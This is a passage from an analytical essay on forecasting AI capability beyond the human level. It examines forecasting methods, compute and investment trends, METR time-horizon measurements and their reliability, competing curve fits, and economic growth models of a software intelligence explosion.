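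The blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* rejects this view of decisions. Its alternative is to propose several options, criticise each one and choose the one that holds up best, without assigning probabilities. Even if we do assign probabilities, a decision requires less precision than the reply suggests. Say law school costs $200,000 and is worth $1 million if AGI does not arrive, but nothing if it does. Enrolling then makes sense whenever the chance of AGI is below 80%. A student who enrols on this basis has to believe the chance is below that, but doesn't have to decide whether it is 10% or 40%.

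Critics of forecasting make such commitments too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at Metaculus at the time, asks by how much. She argues that words like "negligible" are also forecasts, but less clear ones because people interpret them very differently.

The blogger Scott Alexander similarly observes that a 5% chance and a 25% chance are both "unlikely" but may call for different actions (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024). He also denies that a probability has to convey how much evidence lies behind it. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin we know is fair, and also for a coin we know is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle.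 They object to the lack of evidence for these particular numbers, not to giving unique events a probability.

Alexander goes further and says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. This rule fails for magnitudes. A person who knows nothing about how far AI will exceed us would give 50% to "more than 10 times" and, by the same reasoning, 50% to "more than 10,000 times". Together, these answers leave no chance of anything in between, and a person who knows nothing has no basis for ruling that out. A probability for a magnitude forecast has to come from evidence about magnitudes.

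Another reply is that people can criticise an explicit model in ways they can't criticise an intuition. The AI Futures Project concedes that its models are far less certain than physicists' models, but holds that judgement combined with modelling is better than judgement alone. When outside critics found errors in its 2025 timelines model, it could correct the errors and report how far the dates moved. This is an advantage, but forecasters still need judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so the final figure always includes a guess about whether the model is right.

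Hickman also argues that we should use people's skill on short-range questions to decide whom to trust on long-range ones. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, we should discount their opinion that AI is all hype. She uses a geopolitical example to show that forecasters can handle events without an obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. One event cannot show that any of these percentages was correct, but the forecasters were moving in the right direction while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion.

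It is unclear how far such skill extends to superintelligence. It probably helps to some extent, because a person who understands why AI improved last year has some insight into next year. But that insight may not apply ten years from now, or once AI does most of the research.

### The methods in use and their gaps

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasting by the research organisation RAND, divides the quantitative methods into four groups. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed and checked it. The second column below sorts the four groups by Narayanan and Kapoor's three kinds of support.

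| Method | Main support | Weaknesses that RAND identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Judgement | Wording changes the answers greatly, and experts have no record of predicting AGI |
| Prediction markets and crowd forecasts | Judgement, with scores or money at stake | Questions need narrow definitions, and distant ones tie up money for years |
| Models based on computing power | Theory, mostly untested | Modest changes to the inputs can move the date by decades |
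| Extrapolation of trends | Past observations | It cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and benchmarks may not measure general ability |

Sarma and colleagues also treat companies' investment in AI as an indirect signal. The biggest spenders often predict the earliest dates, so their spending and predictions are not independent evidence.

RAND's ratings of these signals are useful because they separate the inputs from the conclusions. RAND rates growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation and data used in training, as medium, and specific dates as low. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. As RAND describes them, all four methods produce dates or, in some models,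 the time from human-level to superhuman AI, but none estimates how many times greater than human ability an AI's ability would be.

The most serious gap is that nobody can yet check a forecaster's record on AGI itself. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks also become less useful once models reach the top scores or the questions appear in their training data. RAND proposes tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, independent teams that rebuild the models and look for flaws, and better data from AI companies on how much of their research AI is doing. These measures would improve date forecasts considerably but would help magnitude forecasts less, because even a perfect record on milestones below the human level is little evidence of how far AI could surpass it.

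Forecasts of AGI, unlike forecasts of an asteroid's path, can also change what they predict. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract investment that brings it sooner, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

### Ranges, conditions and scenarios

Some researchers accept that a single probability is too precise but still want to forecast. One option is an interval probability, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines as a range of possible probabilities. The 35–65% chance in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update has this form.

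A range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at between 5% and 60%. It should test AI systems if testing would be worthwhile even at 5%, and reject a restriction that wouldn't be worthwhile even at 60%. But if a measure would be worthwhile at 40% and not at 10%, the range isn't enough to decide, and someone has to choose which end to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this trade-off for harms caused by AI, where using the upper end is more cautious and using the lower end avoids unnecessary regulation. That choice depends on values as well as evidence. A very wide range is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, so a forecaster deserves little credit for giving one.

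Another approach is to look for a threshold instead of estimating the probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of AI catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, but doesn't predict the probability itself. As with the law student, we then need to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens. Sarma and colleagues favour this form because decision-makers can't tell from a plain 20% whether their own actions would change it. Suppose superintelligence by 2030 has a 60% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI down and a 20% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown has a 25% chance, the overall figure is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Two people who disagree about the 50% can then find out whether they disagree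 about the technology or about politics. But if a slowdown happens, nobody will ever learn whether the 60% was right.

Scenarios don't need probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two conditions in which probabilities can't be used. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, we can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In the second, "radical uncertainty", we can't even list all the events. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI planning with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack if it is plausible and would have serious consequences, even if they haven't agreed on how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

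But planners can't prepare for everything, and when they call one scenario plausible and ignore another, they are making a rough judgement of probability. Scenarios are most useful for choosing actions that need few resources or help in many possible futures, but they can't justify a number, and good scenario writers don't use them for that.

### Six premises behind a full forecast

A full forecast has the form "AI will have M times human ability by year Y, with probability p". It needs six premises:

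- **A unit.** "M times human ability" has a definite meaning.
- **Continuing inputs.** Companies keep increasing the computing power, data and research effort that go into AI. RAND's review largely assumes this, although it warns that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could bring a new "AI winter".
- **A stable link from inputs to ability.** Further inputs keep producing gains at a predictable rate, including beyond the human level.
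- **A feedback loop of known strength.** AI speeds up AI research by an amount that the forecaster can estimate.
- **Headroom.** An ability M times that of humans is possible.
- **No deliberate slowdown.** Governments and companies do not choose to hold AI back.

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive requires less. It needs a definition of superintelligence, but not a ratio scale. It must be possible for AI to become much better than the best humans, but not necessarily 10,000 times better. The feedback loop is also unnecessary if ordinary progress is fast enough.

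If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. So even though each premise is likely to be true, at least one is probably false. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six hold is about 0.53.

This calculation is a useful warning against a persuasive story with many steps, but it is easy to misuse because the number of premises is partly the author's choice. If we split each premise in two and again give every part a probability of 0.8, the result drops to 0.07, although nothing in the world has changed. The unit is also a special case, because without one the forecast is meaningless rather than improbable.

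The premises are not independent either. If more computing power keeps producing better AI, investors have a reason to keep paying for it, and better AI is more useful in AI research. Forecasters should therefore give each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. If the first has 0.8 and each of the other five has 0.95, the probability that all six hold is 0.62. One premise can also make another less likely, since very fast progress might frighten governments into a slowdown. Lowering the last premise's probability to 0.7 reduces the total to 0.46.

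The feedback loop probably affects the other premises most. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models so capable that claims about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the AI systems, such as the need for real-world feedback, to limit the pace. But they have acknowledged, as quoted in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

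The individual probabilities are uncertain too. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, multiplied a chain of such probabilities, some of them uncertain by orders of magnitude, and estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6%. He warned that "means are misleading" in such cases. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% has a mean estimate of about 5%, far from both. The mean is still the right number for a single bet, but it doesn't show how much the estimate could change with further research.

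Finally, a failed premise may delay the outcome rather than prevent it. Suppose superintelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, reaching that level would take four years. At about threefold a year, which is half that rate on a logarithmic scale, it would take eight. Sarma and colleagues' summary of expert positions shows the same pattern. People who think current methods are sufficient with small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs some new architectures expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. In 2025, three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates two to four years later, to between 2030 and 2035, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier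 again.

So 0.26 would be the chance of reaching M by year Y, not the chance of ever reaching it. Slower investment, weaker returns or a temporary pause would make a forecast for 2034 false, but a forecast for 2050 could still be true. If there is so little headroom that ability levels off at five times the human level, a forecast of 10,000 times would be false for any date.

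## Do trends in AI capability support extrapolation beyond the human level?

Two of the six premises behind a full forecast concern trends. One is that the inputs to AI will keep growing, and the other is that they will keep producing predictable gains, even beyond the human level. Growth in inputs is easier to check, because analysts can count chips, power plants and dollars.

### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. The more computation they use, the smaller the model's prediction error, and the relationship is so regular that researchers call it a scaling law. In its simplest form,

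error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. With b = 0.05, a realistic value for language models, ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Ten thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.63. Suppose the error starts at 2.0 in the usual units, which makes the model about as unsure as someone choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely words. After the 10,000-fold increase the error is 1.26, equivalent to about 3.5 equally likely words. More detailed versions of the law add a floor, because nobody can predict every word that another person will write.

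A scaling law is a sound basis for predicting a somewhat larger model's error, but not its abilities. The error is an average over all words, and predicting most words depends on grammar, common phrases and well-known facts. One wrong symbol among thousands can ruin a proof but hardly changes the average. Nor does anything special happen to a model's abilities when its error passes the human level. Language models became better than people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still far worse at most intellectual work.

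Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula above doesn't cover gains from reinforcement learning.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable at any given time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold). Compute has grown because developers run more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips.

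Better algorithms add to this growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of about two. That factor is much less certain than the growth in training compute, because researchers have to infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one.

Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 625. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why growth might depart from these trends are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research itself, which could push growth above the trend.

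Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown by about 1.4 times each year. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomical, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing made up for this, training compute would grow by 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 times a year instead of 5, or by a factor of about 160 over four years instead of 625.

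Chips are another constraint. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Training runs that grow 3.6-fold a year would then need a share of the world's chips that grows 1.4-fold a year, or about fourfold in four years.

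The leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for now they have room to grow their compute faster than the world total. Epoch AI thinks they may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could not speed up much without dramatic changes in the economy.

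Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate applies to a company's whole stock of hardware, but individual training runs could grow faster for a while.

Electricity is a constraint mainly after 2030. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At the same pace they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today.

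Money is probably not the immediate obstacle, as Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building programme in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* But Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, one in four years would cost $150 billion, and one in eight years would cost more than $22 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output.

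Compute could plausibly keep growing fast until about 2030, though perhaps more slowly than it has recently. Forecasters can't assume that today's growth will last until 2034 unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters also need a trend in what AI can do. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, regardless of how fast the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method.

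METR began with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Each task came with a program that checked the result. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

Software engineers made timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

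Each AI then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

log(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(task length)

A more capable AI has a higher α, while β determines how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which those odds are even. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles. It succeeds on 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

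Finally, METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use the release dates, so the exponential growth is an observation and doesn't follow from the method.

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January 2026 results, gives a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

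### Longer tasks and harder judgements

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that measuring this progress is becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's new task collection includes much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

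METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one of them, AI models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. It works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

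AI is improving at judgement too. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But there are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling therefore applies to work with checkable answers, while a superintelligence would also have to excel at work without them.

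The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks the trend is misleading even for technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their staff give to AI. Faisal reports that Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, at an 80% success rate. The horizons Naam derived from the METR trend for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

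His comparison is indirect, because he estimated the METR horizons from the models' ECI scores. Naam also responds to the objection that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so some gap surely exists.

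A constant gap would matter little for dates, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If that continues, the horizon doubles more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, but four months is too short to establish this.

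### A horizon 10,000 times longer

A 10,000-fold longer horizon requires about 13.3 doublings, which would take four years at 3.6 months each or almost eight years at seven months each. Starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, the horizon would reach 400,000 hours in late 2030 or in the summer of 2034. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200 years of full-time work for one expert.

The slower calculation gives the same multiple and year as Son's 2024 forecast, but it doesn't support his forecast, because a longer task can involve more work without requiring more ability. One person might need 200 years to translate a large library, although a good translator could do any page in an hour. Conversely, an idea that transforms a science may take its discoverer an afternoon, though other experts might never have had it.

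An AI's time horizon could grow without the AI gaining any new ability. Suppose an AI can do every one-hour step of a project, but in each step has a 1.7% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole project. It completes 40 steps in a row about half the time, because 0.983⁴⁰ ≈ 0.5. To complete 400,000 steps half the time, it would have to reduce the chance of a ruinous mistake about 10,000-fold, to one in 577,000 per step, but it would not have to do any new kind of step.

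*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming puzzles to test a model in which an AI's chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need. This model ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as METR's curve did. The study therefore treats horizons as summaries of results on a particular benchmark, which depend on the choice of tasks and human baseline, rather than as measurements of how AI solves problems.

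An AI that could do 200 years of an expert's work on one project would be extraordinary, but it might not meet the standard for ASI set by Genewein and colleagues. That standard, ten years of work by 20,000 experts, amounts to 200,000 years of labour, or about ten million working weeks. Even if we ignore the difference between a team and one person working for that long, going from week-long tasks to tasks of that length would take about 23 doublings, or seven years at 3.6 months each.

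### How reliable the horizons are

The calculation above assumes that every doubling is an equally large step. METR fits its curve on the assumption that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this assumption on METR's earlier data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Allowing the amount to vary gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fitting.

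Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with human completion time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. An AI therefore improved much less when its horizon grew from three minutes to 30 than when it grew from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The reanalysis also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to the time humans need for a task. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may be a better guide to ability on METR's test than to the length of task an AI can complete. If so, the trend is real, but "minutes" is partly a label for a scale that has no natural units.

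METR's tasks took people at most about 30 hours, and the reanalysis found no reason in principle why the pattern should hold for longer ones. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, perhaps because they break up into similar pieces, a small improvement in AI would greatly lengthen the horizon. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving.

Errors in the human timings are another concern. METR's original analysis averages the times of successful attempts only and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, repeats the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

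The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks. If METR did, its human times for the long tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

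Measurements are also least precise for the best models, which succeed on most of the available tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had overstated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20% and affecting older models less (METR 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

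### Several curves fit the same data

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster has to choose which curve to fit to them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest data, compared its predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

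Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The acceleration looks like a single change of pace around 2024, when developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning.

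WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its data from before reasoning models also covers only about a year, too little for a clear test. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, so Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

On each measure, several other curves that rise faster than a straight line did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of its eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not have revealed one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same ambiguity in METR's data alone. Four reasonable models fitted the data equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

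The table below shows how this can happen, using three invented curves for the 50% horizon that all pass through 24 minutes in November 2024 and 40 hours in November 2026. On the steady curve, the horizon grows tenfold every year, doubling every 3.6 months. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. On the levelling curve, each year's growth, measured in powers of ten, is two-thirds of the previous year's.

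| November | Steady | Accelerating | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 2025 | 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 2027 | 400 hours | 1,050 hours | 137 hours |
| 2028 | 4,000 hours (2 years of work) | 105,000 hours (52 years) | 310 hours (2 months) |
| 2030 | 400,000 hours (200 years) | Infinite | 770 hours (5 months) |

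In November 2025 the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by a factor of two, which is within the possible error in the human timings. Cotra's figure of about five hours for the best model measured by early January 2026 doesn't rule out any of them. By 2028 the accelerating curve is more than 300 times higher than the levelling one, which never exceeds about 1,600 hours (less than ten months of work).

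Forecasters therefore need reasons for their choice that don't come from the curve itself. One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small part of their compute. On this basis, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this yet. Another reason is that compute will probably grow more slowly after 2030.

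The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI may speed up AI research. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Past changes of pace are also evidence against a fixed relationship between inputs and ability. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. When horizons doubled every seven months, each tenfold increase in compute came with a horizon about 5.5 times longer. Now that they double every 3.6 months, the same increase comes with a horizon about 27 times longer. *METR Time Horizons* attributes such gains to new methods that don't need much more compute. A forecast based on the old relationship would have been too low. Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon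 of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what METR has since found.

Assuming that the steady trend will continue is a reasonable default for the next year or two, since it has held so far and no alternative clearly predicts better. The assumption is much less reliable over the 13 doublings needed for a factor of 10,000.

### Tasks that nobody can time

By November 2027 the three curves in the table would be far enough apart to distinguish, but only if METR could measure horizons of hundreds of hours. If four engineers each spent 1,000 hours on one task at $100 an hour, timing that task would cost $400,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $12 million. Each engineer would need six months, and AI would have improved by then. Cotra doubts that her colleagues can create tasks that can measure the best models. AI agents have already written a web browser and a compiler, though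 imperfectly, and she thinks such projects would take people weeks or months.

Expert estimates can replace measured completion times up to a certain task length, since a manager who has run many six-month projects can judge fairly well how long another will take. Nobody has that kind of experience with a 200-year task, and a problem that no person has solved has no human completion time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on measurements of how long tasks take people. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In principle, that trend could continue beyond the human level if researchers kept supplying harder tests. But the scores would show how far AI exceeded people only if people had taken the same tests.

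Measuring AI against people's actual success rates doesn't solve the problem either. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed 50% standard probably understates progress towards human-level ability, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. The figure in its title equals 3.7 million years of full-time work, and the post concedes that such estimates are very sensitive to the human baseline. If an AI became more reliable than people on tasks of every length, its horizon relative to theirs would be infinite, because there would be no length at which people did as well. This would be true whether the AI was slightly better than every expert or vastly better.

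## Would AI that does AI research cause runaway progress?

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find. Each improvement in AI helps researchers look for the next one, which is usually harder to find. Progress runs away only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

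Most of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone produce runaway progress on a fixed stock of computing hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

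### The standard growth model

The usual starting point is an equation for research in general that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given amount of hardware can do. Then

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times the growth. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the growth rate halves each time S quadruples, unless research labour grows. A fixed human staff therefore makes slower and slower progress.

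Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S = a × S^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

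The same ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the twofold increase needed to keep progress at the same pace. At r = 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, so progress slows.

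As an example, take β = 0.5 and suppose that the first doubling of S takes six months. If r = 1.2, then λ = 0.6 and λ − β = 0.1, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93 times as long as the one before. The time needed for a 10,000-fold gain, in units of the first doubling, is

(1 − 10,000^(−0.1)) / (1 − 2^(−0.1)) ≈ 9

or 4.5 years. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the same gain takes about 21 times as long as the first doubling.

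| r | Software gain after 2 years | Time to a 10,000-fold gain | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12-fold | 10.5 years | 15 months |
| 1.0 | 16-fold | 6.6 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 23-fold | 4.5 years | 2.4 months |

Two years into full automation, the three cases would still differ by less than a factor of two, so runaway progress can look much like ordinary progress for some time.

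At r = 1.2, the equation also implies that S reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation could still be accurate over a large range of S before something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, becomes important.

### More efficient is not the same as more intelligent

The 10,000-fold gain in this example is in efficiency. The same chips could run 10,000 times as many AI researchers, but none would be more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says that an intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

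The standard model treats ability as a quantity of labour. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students could do that, gains in ability would speed up research more than one would estimate by counting researchers.

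The equation also has no ceiling. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because of computational and physical limits, and that it is uncertain how far away these limits are. A modeller can add a ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − S/S_max), which is close to 1 at first and falls to zero as S approaches S_max. The value of r then affects how soon S gets close to S_max, but the modeller has to supply S_max, which determines the size of the eventual gain. The model can therefore help to forecast when software will reach a given efficiency, but not how far efficiency will eventually rise.

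In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), who work with the research organisation Forethought, added a ceiling on software efficiency. Their model starts when AI can replace human AI researchers entirely. They assumed that this would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software efficiency could then rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits. They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth in the same time.

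If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gain is four years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden's figures therefore imply a chance of between 20% and 60% that such a gain would happen within a single year once AI has taken over the research. This is one of the few forecasts of how far AI will go that is based on an explicit calculation. But it is again a forecast of efficiency, and its least certain input is the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden estimated by asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In an online discussion, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is far wider than the model's range. A wider range would make very large gains more likely.

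### How researchers estimate r

AI systems have never done all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research. If software has improved at a steady rate, research labour must have grown just fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find, and r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

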